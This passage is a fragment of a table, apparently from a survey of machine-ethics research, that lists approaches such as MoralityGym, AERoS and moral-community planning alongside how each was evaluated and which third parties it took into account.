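| Industrial ethical controller, by Trentesaux and Karnouskos | Simulation | None separate from the passengers and workers on site |
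| Tests for whole plans, by Lindner and colleagues | Worked examples | People in trolley problems, as facts in the model |
| Ranked values, by Grandi and colleagues | Worked example | People in a hospital corridor, as facts in the model |
| Moral communities, by Nashed and colleagues | Simulation | Other motorists only |
| Planning under moral uncertainty, by Kolker and colleagues | Simulation | A neighbour, as part of the model |
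| Reason-based learning, by Baum, Dargasz and colleagues | Simulation | Simulated people on fixed paths |
| Negotiating robots, by Memon and colleagues | Laboratory | None; only invented users had profiles |
| Cloakroom swarm, by Abeywickrama and colleagues | Proof, simulation and laboratory | None; a marked zone protected the fire exit |
| AERoS, by Abeywickrama and colleagues | Expert review and simulation of its example requirements | Members of the public, in the safety requirements |
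| MoralityGym, by Rosen and colleagues | Simulation | Simulated people, animals and robots |
| City pilots such as Chicago's | Public use | Real passers-by, mostly through complaints and incident reports |
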